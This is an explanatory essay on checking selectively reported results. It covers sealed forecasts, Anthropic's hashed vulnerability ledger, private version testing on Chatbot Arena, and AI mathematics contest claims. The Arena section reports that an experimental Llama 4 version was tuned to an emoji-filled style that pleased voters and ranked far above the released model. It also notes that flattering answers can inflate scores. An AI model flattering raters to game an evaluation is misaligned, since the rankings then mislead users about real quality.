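Such a duty is hard to enforce, because the forecaster can claim to have lost the files. It is easier to enforce with sealed paper notes, because whoever holds them can open them. The French Academy of Sciences, which accepted such notes from scientists, claimed the right in 1860 to open unclaimed ones after a hundred years, although Biagioli writes that many are still sealed. Nobody can recover a prediction from its salted hash without the file. Forecasters could leave copies of their files with a trustee, but they would then have to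 trust the trustee to keep the predictions secret.

Counting unopened forecasts as failures works better because the reason they are unopened doesn't matter. A forecaster who opened only the winning forecast would then have 4 correct answers out of 64, or 6 percent, compared with 50 percent for opening all sixteen. An opened forecast can't score worse than an unopened one, so the forecaster never gains by hiding one. For forecasts stated as probabilities, each unopened one would get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The rule also penalizes honest forecasters who lose a file, but they can avoid this by keeping backups.

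A deposit gives forecasters a financial reason to open their entries. Some blockchain systems keep the deposits of users who fail to reveal what they committed to, according to Chainscore Labs, a blockchain company. If each entry required a $100 deposit, hiding fifteen forecasts would cost $1,500, which would still be profitable if a perfect record brought in $50,000 from new clients. To make hiding them unprofitable, the deposit would have to be more than $3,333 per entry, which would keep out many honest people. A deposit also wouldn't discourage anyone from making sixteen guesses and opening them all, since they would get all their money back.

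All these rules fail if the forecaster can open sixteen accounts. The forecaster seals a different forecast in each account, opens them all on time and gets every deposit back. The forecaster then advertises the one account with a perfect record and abandons the rest, much as a fund company closes its unsuccessful funds. The organizer therefore has to make identities hard to duplicate, for example by checking passports or by accepting only people with an established public reputation.

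Even a passport check wouldn't stop sixteen friends from dividing the sixteen forecasts among themselves and promoting whoever won. The organizer could then ask the winner four new questions and count only that person's answers. If each question were an even bet, a winner who had only been lucky would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

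## Anthropic's ledger of sealed vulnerability reports

Researchers who find a security flaw in someone else's software have a better reason for secrecy than most forecasters, because publishing the details too early would help attackers. They normally report the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publish once the maintainers have had time to release a fix. Until then, the public cannot verify what the researchers say they found.

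In April 2026 Anthropic asked the public to take a great deal on trust. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company's new model had found thousands of serious flaws, and that over 99 percent of the flaws it had found had no patch yet. Outsiders couldn't repeat the search, because Anthropic let only selected organizations use the model, through a program called Project Glasswing. Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes", and they wanted to know how often the model had raised false alarms.

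### Fifteen hashes

Anthropic published 15 hashes as partial evidence for its claim about thousands of vulnerabilities. Seven are of written reports and eight are of files that demonstrate a flaw. Three of the reports seem to have a matching demonstration, so the hashes probably cover about twelve discoveries. Even if Anthropic published all the reports and files behind the hashes and all were genuine, they would prove only a tiny part of that claim.

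Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. All 15 documents were still sealed on July 17, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has opened any since. That didn't necessarily break the promise, since the document for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement wasn't due until August 20. The announcement gave no reporting dates, so readers can't work out when each document was due.

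Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the hashed files "could be empty". A hash shows that Anthropic had some file in April, but readers can't tell whether the file describes a real flaw until they can open it. Anthropic can't substitute a better file later, because the method from the 2007 election demonstration isn't practical with these hashes.

Some of the twelve discoveries may already be public. One was in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps different users' software apart on a shared computer. Anthropic has since published a flaw in Firecracker, one such program. It could be the same flaw, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this until the company opens the April document.

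### What the ledger seals and when it opens

Anthropic started a much larger scheme on May 22, when its progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a dashboard of counts and a public ledger of hashes. Each entry is the hash of a document about one flaw in open-source software.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the document names the project, the exact version of the code and the location of the flaw. It also describes the flaw, gives steps to reproduce it, and records when it was discovered and how severe it is rated. The document includes the hash of a separate demonstration file, so Anthropic can't change that file either. The listed contents don't include a salt, but a detailed technical report is much harder to guess than a one-line prediction. Anthropic can leave blank any fields it doesn't yet know or chooses not to commit to, so a sealed document may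 not contain everything listed.

The public learns about each flaw in stages:

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and an identifier that links to the report |

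At the last stage, anyone can download the original document and check it against the hash in the ledger. A match doesn't prove that the flaw is real, but a programmer can test that by following the document's steps on the version of the code it names.

Under its rules, Anthropic never removes a hash. If it withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay in the ledger with a note of the withdrawal. Clinical trial registries have a similar rule and never delete a trial. But when Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, readers can't see what the report contained. Anthropic may have withdrawn it because the finding was a false alarm, because someone else already knew about it, or because Anthropic corrected a detail, which produces a new hash and a new entry. Anthropic can also withdraw a report after publishing it, which removes the text but leaves the hash and identifiers.

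### Which count supports which claim

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 7,349 ledger entries as of November 2. By then, its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, and 6,009 were confirmed as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629. On November 30, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still used the November 2 figures for reports and patches.

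Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside firm's review. The numbers therefore don't form a single sequence, and each claim needs its own denominator.

| Question | Counts to compare | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the reviewed candidates were real? | 6,009 of 6,376 | 94% |
| How many candidates have outside firms reviewed? | 6,376 of 37,966 | 17% |
| How many reports went through an outside firm before reaching a maintainer? | 1,862 of 5,087 | 37% |
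| How many reported flaws have maintainers patched? | 629 of 5,087 | 12% |

The dashboard is easy to misread because it uses "disclosed" to mean "reported to maintainers", not made public. Coopersmith (2026) pointed this out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* the day after the launch, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 percent.

The 94 percent figure answers Schneier and Lie's question well for the candidates that firms reviewed. It may not hold for the other 31,590, because the reviewed sample wasn't random: Anthropic gave priority to flaws that looked serious. The figure also includes real flaws that someone had already reported or that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it doesn't measure how many new and useful discoveries the models made.

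The May progress report has better figures for serious flaws. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (91 percent) were real, but only 1,094 (62 percent) deserved that rating. Anthropic applied the 62 percent to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious. That was the right percentage to use if the unreviewed candidates resembled the reviewed ones.

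The dashboard's own comparison of ratings makes the model look much more accurate. Outside firms reviewed 1,430 ledger entries that the model rated high or critical, and they put 1,373 of them (96 percent) in one of those two categories. Newer models may rate flaws better, but much of the difference probably comes from survivorship bias, because the ledger lists only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. This excludes false alarms and may exclude many flaws that the firms considered minor.

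Maintainers agreed with the model's severity ratings far less often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws both had rated, the model called 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Anthropic explains that maintainers often have their own severity rules, which the model doesn't have.

### Totals that changed

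In November, Anthropic lowered its totals for reported flaws, direct reports and maintainers' acknowledgments. It had found that many reports described the same flaw as another report, so it marked them as duplicates and stopped counting them. It also stopped counting some withdrawn findings.

The correction seems to have been large. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), Anthropic said in October that maintainers who accepted bulk submissions had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports. The November total for direct reports was 3,225, and the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates, about the difference between the two totals. Readers could see roughly how many duplicates Anthropic had found because it keeps their hashes. The 37,966 candidates may still include many unnoticed duplicates, since most haven't been reviewed.

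Between August 26 and November 2, the number of reviewed candidates rose by 1,368, but the number of confirmed ones rose by 1,433. At least 65 of the added confirmations therefore didn't come from newly reviewed candidates. The firms may have changed their verdicts on older candidates, or Anthropic may have changed how it counts. So the rise in the confirmation rate from 91.4 to 94.2 percent isn't due only to better results from new reviews.

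Patrick Garrity, who audits the ledger for the security company VulnCheck, also had doubts about that increase. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that it is odd for the rate to rise while the ledger fills with duplicates and withdrawals. But duplicates of real flaws count as confirmed under Anthropic's definition, so they wouldn't lower the rate.

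VulnCheck also contrasted the 37,966 candidates with 217 fixes, a figure that *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated to a wider audience. That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported to them. The 217 also includes only entries marked as fixed in the ledger, while the dashboard shows 629 patches.

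Garrity had noticed the same kind of gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. Anthropic usually waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, but by November 2 all 421 patches were older than that, and the ledger still showed only 217. Some of the 421 may have turned out to be duplicates, and Anthropic can extend the wait. For now, readers have to trust Anthropic for about two-thirds of the patches it counts.

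### Dates, omissions and deadlines

A hash fixes the text of a report, but the ledger doesn't prove when Anthropic wrote it, so it doesn't show that Anthropic made its claims before anyone knew the results. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic acknowledges that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An early version of Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* gave a stronger assurance, describing each hash as "published immediately as proof of possession".

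Anthropic has added hashes in occasional large batches, so a hash with a July date might have first appeared in late August. If another researcher announced the same flaw in between, the ledger couldn't prove that Anthropic had found it first. Such overlaps do happen. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws listed in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic may well have discovered them independently, but a skeptic can rely only on the date when someone outside the company first saw each hash. Sending new hashes to a public timestamping service every day would solve this problem at almost no cost.

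The record is also incomplete. A candidate that a firm rejects doesn't have to enter the ledger, so readers can find the 367 rejections only by subtracting one of Anthropic's totals from another. The ledger also doesn't cover the Glasswing partners' own software. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in that software, and readers can't check that number against any list of hashes.

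Some of the omissions do not make Anthropic look better. By November, VulnCheck had found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the standard public catalogue of software flaws, while the dashboard counted 230. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger lacked even the one catalogued flaw that Anthropic had named in April. Anthropic has since added it.

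Anthropic defined in advance part of what would count as a failure. Its policy gave maintainers 90 days before publication, so outsiders could tell when a deadline was missed. By June 9, Garrity had found ten sealed reports past the deadline, with another 168 due within a month. On November 16, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some reports of high and critical flaws were overdue. It didn't say how many, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days, until mid-December.

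For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic will shorten the window to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. It says the flaws won't stay secret for long because other AI models are increasingly likely to find them. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still lets Anthropic grant a 14-day extension or change a deadline in unusual circumstances. Some flexibility is sensible, because publishing a dangerous flaw on time could harm the software's users. But it also means an overdue report is never clear evidence that Anthropic had something to hide, so readers can't simply count unopened entries as failures, the way they could with sealed forecasts.

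### A better model or a bigger search

Even a complete ledger wouldn't show how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models, because the number of flaws found also depends on how hard Anthropic looked. Carlini and colleagues disclosed the search effort behind one find, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. They warned that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. The other runs produced several dozen more findings.

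Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on a set of security tests, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Those tests mostly measured how well models exploit known flaws. The evidence on finding new ones was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

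Some evidence suggests that other AI tools could have found the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small public models recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large project. Mythos Preview also found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily audited projects, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find.

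Curl later received reports from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October. By November, curl's maintainers had ruled that 19 of 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt the 94 percent confirmation rate. However, OSS Scanner sends reports before any person has reviewed them, so the curl results are better evidence about the unreviewed candidates than about the reviewed ones.

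A fairer comparison would give old and new models the same software and the same budget. Anthropic came close in an internal test that ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, compared with about 250 to 275 for each of two earlier models. That suggests a real improvement in finding flaws, although the test did not hold the cost of the runs equal.

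## Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Like the fund companies, an AI developer can test several versions of a model privately and release the one that does best. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of AI models, let developers do this. It started in 2023 as a university project, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting on Chatbot Arena works. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models that the site picks and labels A and B. The visitor votes for one, calls a tie or rejects both, and learns the models' names only afterward, so a model can't win votes on its reputation.

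The site can't simply rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents. It gives each model a score instead, and sets all the scores together so that they fit the record of votes as closely as possible. The gap between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that is 10 points ahead should win 51 percent of the votes that aren't ties, and one that is 100 points ahead should win 64 percent. The leading models are very close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) noted that the top model beat the 20th in 58 percent of votes, which implies a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place. A model that gains ten points by luck can therefore move up three places.

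### Asking the models who they are

The main evidence on private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and twelve colleagues. Eight of the thirteen worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. In November 2024 they asked the organizers why visitors saw Cohere's model so rarely, and learned in the discussion that some developers were testing several versions privately.

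Singh and colleagues collected records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers, but the organizers had removed the private models from the data they released. To find those models, the researchers wrote a program that used the site like an ordinary visitor. Between January and March 2025, it ran 5,864 comparisons, asking the models "Who are you?" and recording the answers. The program should not have affected the ranking, because it voted only for ties and the site discards votes on conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

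The researchers traced many of the unreleased models to their developers through the models' own answers. For example, 73 answers from a model codenamed "kronus" identified it as Llama, Meta's family of models. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from a university. Another 16 from Meta were on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They couldn't trace 14 other models to any developer.

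Models sometimes misidentify their developer. Six of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT or as a Google model. The attribution to Meta is also less certain for seven of the 27 models, because the program got only one to four identifying answers from each. But it got at least eight from each of the other 20, and LMArena did not dispute the count when it replied to the paper.

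The practice may have started earlier. On 14 November 2024 a Google model took first place. An OpenAI model overtook it on the 20th, and a different Google version regained first place the next day. Singh and colleagues thought this unlikely unless Google had been testing several versions at once.

### What the best of 27 is worth

How much a developer gains from testing 27 versions depends on how different the versions are. If all 27 are identical, their scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of the 27 scores is on average two standard deviations above the mean, so the developer gains about 13 points.

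Other estimates are similar. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used real votes from the site to project a gain of 10 points for 27 versions with 3,464 votes each. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. Near the top of the leaderboard, a gain of this size from luck alone moves a model up about three or four places.

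The gain is much larger when the versions' true scores differ. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example figure from Singh and colleagues. Adding luck raises the standard deviation to 21 points (√(20² + 6.3²)), and the best of 27 versions gains 42 points. Luck accounts for only 9 percent of the variance (6.3² / 21²), so it contributes about 4 of those points. The other 38 come from voters preferring that version to the average one.

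Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain from private testing as bias, which is too harsh, because a developer that releases the more popular version has earned most of its higher score. But private testing still gives that developer an advantage over a rival that doesn't know it is available. In one of their simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger one by testing several models and publishing the best, while the stronger developer submitted only one.

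In the paper's main simulation, a developer that tested 20 versions and published the best gained about 50 points. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten versions, which would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points. Only the developers know how much their private versions differed, so it is unclear whether even a 50-point gain is typical.

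The researchers also tested the effect on the site itself. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap.

They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Given the margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 34 points only about one time in twenty, so the 38-point gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions. However, one pair is weak evidence of how much versions usually vary.

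Private testing also gives developers more data, because every version they enter receives visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models that anyone can download had together received 30 percent. When they trained a small model partly on conversations from the site, its win rate against a Llama model on 500 of the site's questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that an AI judge, rather than visitors, had scored these answers. The objection is fair, but the result still suggests that the data would help a developer do well on the site.

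### The Llama 4 that voters liked

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. In its announcement, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Meta reported "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" for the model Llama 4 Maverick (the site's scores resemble Elo chess ratings). This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

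The Maverick that people could download was a different model. Users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard. LMArena added the public version to the site, and by April 12 it ranked 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

Meta's claim was true, and its announcement included the word "experimental", but a reader could easily have taken 1,417 as the score of the model Meta was releasing. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons so that people could see what voters had liked. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena was also partly responsible, since it had ranked a model that the public couldn't get.

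Luck in picking the best of 27 privately tested versions can't explain most of the fall from second to 32nd. If the versions had been identical, picking the top scorer would have inflated its score by about 13 points, or roughly four places. Meta may also have used the tests to find out which style voters preferred, but any gain from that would reflect a real difference between versions rather than luck. Meta hasn't published the private versions' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the testing helped.

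A rank of 32nd also doesn't prove that the released model was bad at practical work. The Decoder pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. The ranking measures which answers visitors prefer, and that can depend on a model's tone as well as its accuracy.

### The operators' reply

LMArena denied having an unstated policy, pointing out that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple versions of a model. The old rules evidently allowed private testing without making clear the most important point, that developers could enter many versions at once.

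LMArena also denied favoring large companies. Any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and LMArena had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is good evidence that it didn't turn smaller companies away. However, developers who hadn't heard of the option couldn't use it. Cohere learned that others were testing several versions only after it contacted the organizers, and some of its nine tests were for the paper.

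LMArena's objections to the numbers were stronger. It said the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread between versions in their simulation, and that a gain of 100 points had nothing to do with how the site worked. It was also right that the two identical copies had scored within their margins of error. The ranking at the time took those margins into account, so having four models between them didn't necessarily put the copies four places apart. Arena has since started giving every model a unique rank and showing the range of plausible ranks beside it. Readers who look only at the rank are now more likely to mistake luck for a real difference.

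The operators' best argument was that private testing helps users. Developers usually finish with several candidate versions and have to choose one, and thousands of people's votes are probably a better guide than a few employees' opinions. Visitors also get to try new models early. But a developer could still choose the best version if the site published the others' scores, so this argument justifies private testing but not keeping the results secret.

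### When fresh votes remove the advantage

LMArena's last argument was that selection bias quickly disappears as new votes come in. This is true of bias that comes from luck, although the speed depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. LMArena used to publish a privately tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes. If a developer had tested 27 identical versions, the highest-scoring one would start about 16 points too high by luck. If the site averaged old and new votes, another 2,000 votes would reduce that error to 8 points, and reducing it to 2 would take about 14,000 new votes in total.

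Counting only votes cast after a model's release would remove the bias immediately, just as researchers removed it from fund records by excluding the private months. Arena can already restrict votes by date. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on July 12, 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. The changelog doesn't include a reason.

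Fresh votes don't remove real differences between versions. In the example with 42 points, they would take away the 4 that came from luck and leave the other 38. That is fair if voters prefer the version because its answers are more accurate or more useful. If they prefer it because it flatters them or uses more emojis, new voters with the same tastes will keep its score high. More votes would probably not have lowered the experimental Maverick's score much. The score misled people because Meta released a different model, and only votes on the released model could correct that impression.

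Hays and colleagues showed that developers can also benefit from luck without private testing, by publicly submitting several near-identical models. Each model collects its own votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky score. They proposed that developers rank their own models for the site. If the votes contradicted a developer's ranking, all the models involved would get the lowest of their scores.

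Suppose a developer submits a model and an identical copy, and ranks the original first. If the original scores 1,450 and the copy 1,460, both get 1,450. If the original scores 1,460 and the copy 1,450, the scores stand. Either way, the developer's best score is the one the original earned, so a lucky score for the copy doesn't help the developer. In simulations, this rule removed nearly all the benefit of submitting copies and made the ranking more accurate. But it assumes that every submitted model becomes public, so it wouldn't reveal versions that a developer tested privately and withdrew.

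### What changed by late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current rules, fully adopts only one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score and let nobody retract one | Not adopted for unreleased models. Developers get the results privately and can withdraw a model. They can't stop a test of a public model. |
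| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. Developers can test several, and the only limit is the site's capacity. |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Not adopted. |
| Choose models for comparison more fairly | Partly adopted. Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena can make adjustments. |
| List all retired models | Adopted. |

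Since September 18, 2025, Arena has marked the score of every privately tested model as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes after release. It had originally planned to use the label only when a developer tested more than ten models at once, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current rules include no vote threshold, so outsiders can't check whether Arena removes the label too early.

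The other change would probably have prevented the Llama 4 episode. A developer that wants a score before general release must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one on the site. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. These conditions were already in the version of April 30, 2026.

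Arena may have a commercial reason not to go further. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. If the customers include the developers it ranks, Arena could lose business by requiring them to publish every bad result.

A less demanding rule would be to publish only the number of versions tested. Singh and colleagues also recommended that developers disclose how many they had tested before a launch. Arena already has this count for its own site and could print it beside the score without revealing anything else about the unreleased models. Readers still wouldn't know how much the versions differed, but they could tell whether a model was its developer's only entry or the best of 27.

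## AI mathematics claims from the 2025 Olympiad to First Proof

A score on Arena means little to readers who don't know how many versions the developer tried, whereas anyone with enough training can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the developer got it. But a correct proof doesn't show how often the model that wrote it fails.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six problems. It mattered who graded the solutions, because the cutoff for gold was 35 points and losing one point would have meant silver.

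Google DeepMind arranged for the Olympiad's graders to mark its proofs by the standards they used for students. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medalists grade its proofs and posted the proofs online. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without tools or the internet. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher than the model.

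The Olympiad's graders found most of Google's proofs easy to follow, while one reader quoted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* called an OpenAI proof "impenetrable". Unclear proofs are harder to grade, but OpenAI had published its proofs, so anyone who doubted the score could regrade them.

The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produces it. He added that the Olympiad could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced.

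His statement separates two kinds of claim. An existence claim is that a model has produced a correct proof of a particular theorem, and one such proof establishes it, however many attempts failed. A reliability claim is that a model usually solves problems of a certain kind, so checking it requires counting the failures too. "Gold-medal performance" sounds like a reliability claim because a student who wins a medal has had one supervised attempt at each problem.

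### Six students and one answer sheet

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former Olympiad gold medalist, explained on Mastodon that week how much a test's format can change the result. He imagined a national team whose leader gives the students several days, lets them use the internet, or offers hints when they get stuck. The leader could also have all six students try every problem and submit only the best solution to each. If none of the solutions was good enough, the leader could withdraw the team without anyone knowing it had taken part.

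Suppose each student has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, and gets either full marks or nothing. A student working alone averages about 13 points out of 42. If six students all try each problem and their leader can always recognize a correct solution, the team has an 88 percent chance of solving each one (1 − 0.7^6). Its score averages 37 and is usually high enough for a gold medal, even though the students are no better at mathematics.

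Tao said he would not comment on any company's self-reported contest result unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest. Such a disclosure would let readers notice if the company never reported a result, as an entry in a trial registry does. Google's arrangement with the Olympiad's graders made its score more trustworthy but didn't show how many solutions its model had discarded.

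*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) lists what a full claim about AI and mathematics would have to specify: the cost, the amount of human supervision, the tasks, the fields, the success rate and the quality of the work. The 2025 announcements were quite specific about the task but left the success rate open, and one contest with six problems couldn't have established it anyway.

### Ten sealed answers

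In February 2026, a group of mathematicians started First Proof, a project to test AI on problems from their own research. They chose ten that they had solved but had never published proofs for. They posted the answers in encrypted form so that no model could look them up and the organizers could later show that the answers had not been changed. Anyone could work on the problems for a week before the organizers released the solutions.

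OpenAI shared attempts at all ten problems on February 14. Six days later, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) that the company believed had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had initially thought its proof of problem 2 was probably right too, but withdrew that claim after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several other attempts were still under review. The organizers didn't grade the first batch, so the five remaining claims were based on informal expert opinion.

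OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten problems, including the bad ones, so readers could compare its successes with the number of problems. It didn't report how many tries it made, though it said that for some problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

The model also changed during the week, because OpenAI was still training it. It solved problems 9 and 10 early, problem 6 later, and problem 4 two days after that. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. OpenAI disclosed all this and admitted that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

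*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objected that the rules of First Proof prohibited this kind of human input. The organizers later said they had not enforced any rules, and OpenAI wasn't the only entrant to get human help. Several other submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models.

Choosing the best of several proofs is harder than choosing the best of several scores, because someone has to recognize which proof is correct. OpenAI's mistake about problem 2 shows that its reviewers could miss an error. The best-of-N formula therefore gives an upper limit on how much selecting among proofs can help.

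### The organizers run the test

In the first batch, First Proof had sealed its own answers but had no record of what the entrants tried. For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves, on computers they rented, from May 28 to June 1 (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system had to use publicly available models and received all ten problems at once, with 24 hours to answer and no further human input. The organizers published the solutions, costs and logs on June 10.

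The systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times to plan, write and check an answer. A harness can still make a hundred attempts at a proof and keep the best, but it must choose the best one without human help. The logs and the bill show how much work it took.

The organizers recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem. They replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written what. Two or three referees judged each solution, and the editors used their reports to give it one of four ratings:

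- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements were about style.
- **Minor revisions:** an expert could fix the errors so easily that nobody would need to check the correction.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy might work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- **Rejected:** the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

Only solutions with one of the top two ratings passed. The four systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because a technical fault left one of them without an answer to problem 6. Seven problems had at least one passing solution, and for two more the best solution needed major revisions. No system made much progress on problem 4, which is about how maps between four-dimensional boxes can stretch surfaces.

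"Seven out of ten" counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it. This could easily mislead, since four systems that each solved a different two problems would together score eight. Here the figure is close to the best system's own result, which *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave as six or seven.

The mathematicians who contributed the problems also had to state in advance how new and difficult their own proofs were. These statements helped readers judge how significant a success was. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem closely related to a conjecture about Möbius bands, which he had already proved in a published paper. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his published proof. Several solutions reused his terminology, and even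 his labels, without citing him. Without his statement, a reader might have mistaken these for new solutions to a problem on which Schwartz had spent about four years.

Each problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. Before choosing the final ten, the organizers tried the candidates on several AI models, and none of the models solved any of the ten. This screening kept out routine problems, but because the ten were not a random sample of mathematics, the results are weak evidence of how often AI can solve an ordinary research question.

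Nature reported that this was the first test to combine research-level problems, solutions absent from the models' training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. Scores from other tests on the same problems are not always comparable. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that its own harness, Ansatz, passed all ten. An AI verifier accepted nine of the solutions, and the tenth was a partial result that counted as a pass under the study's own criterion. Some searches continued beyond a single run. The paper disclosed all of this and warned that its results were not equivalent to expert grading, but a headline of "ten out of ten" would omit these details.

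### Points for declining to answer

For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof penalized wrong proofs. Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, with at least 0.5 counting as correct, and a system got zero for a problem it declined to answer.

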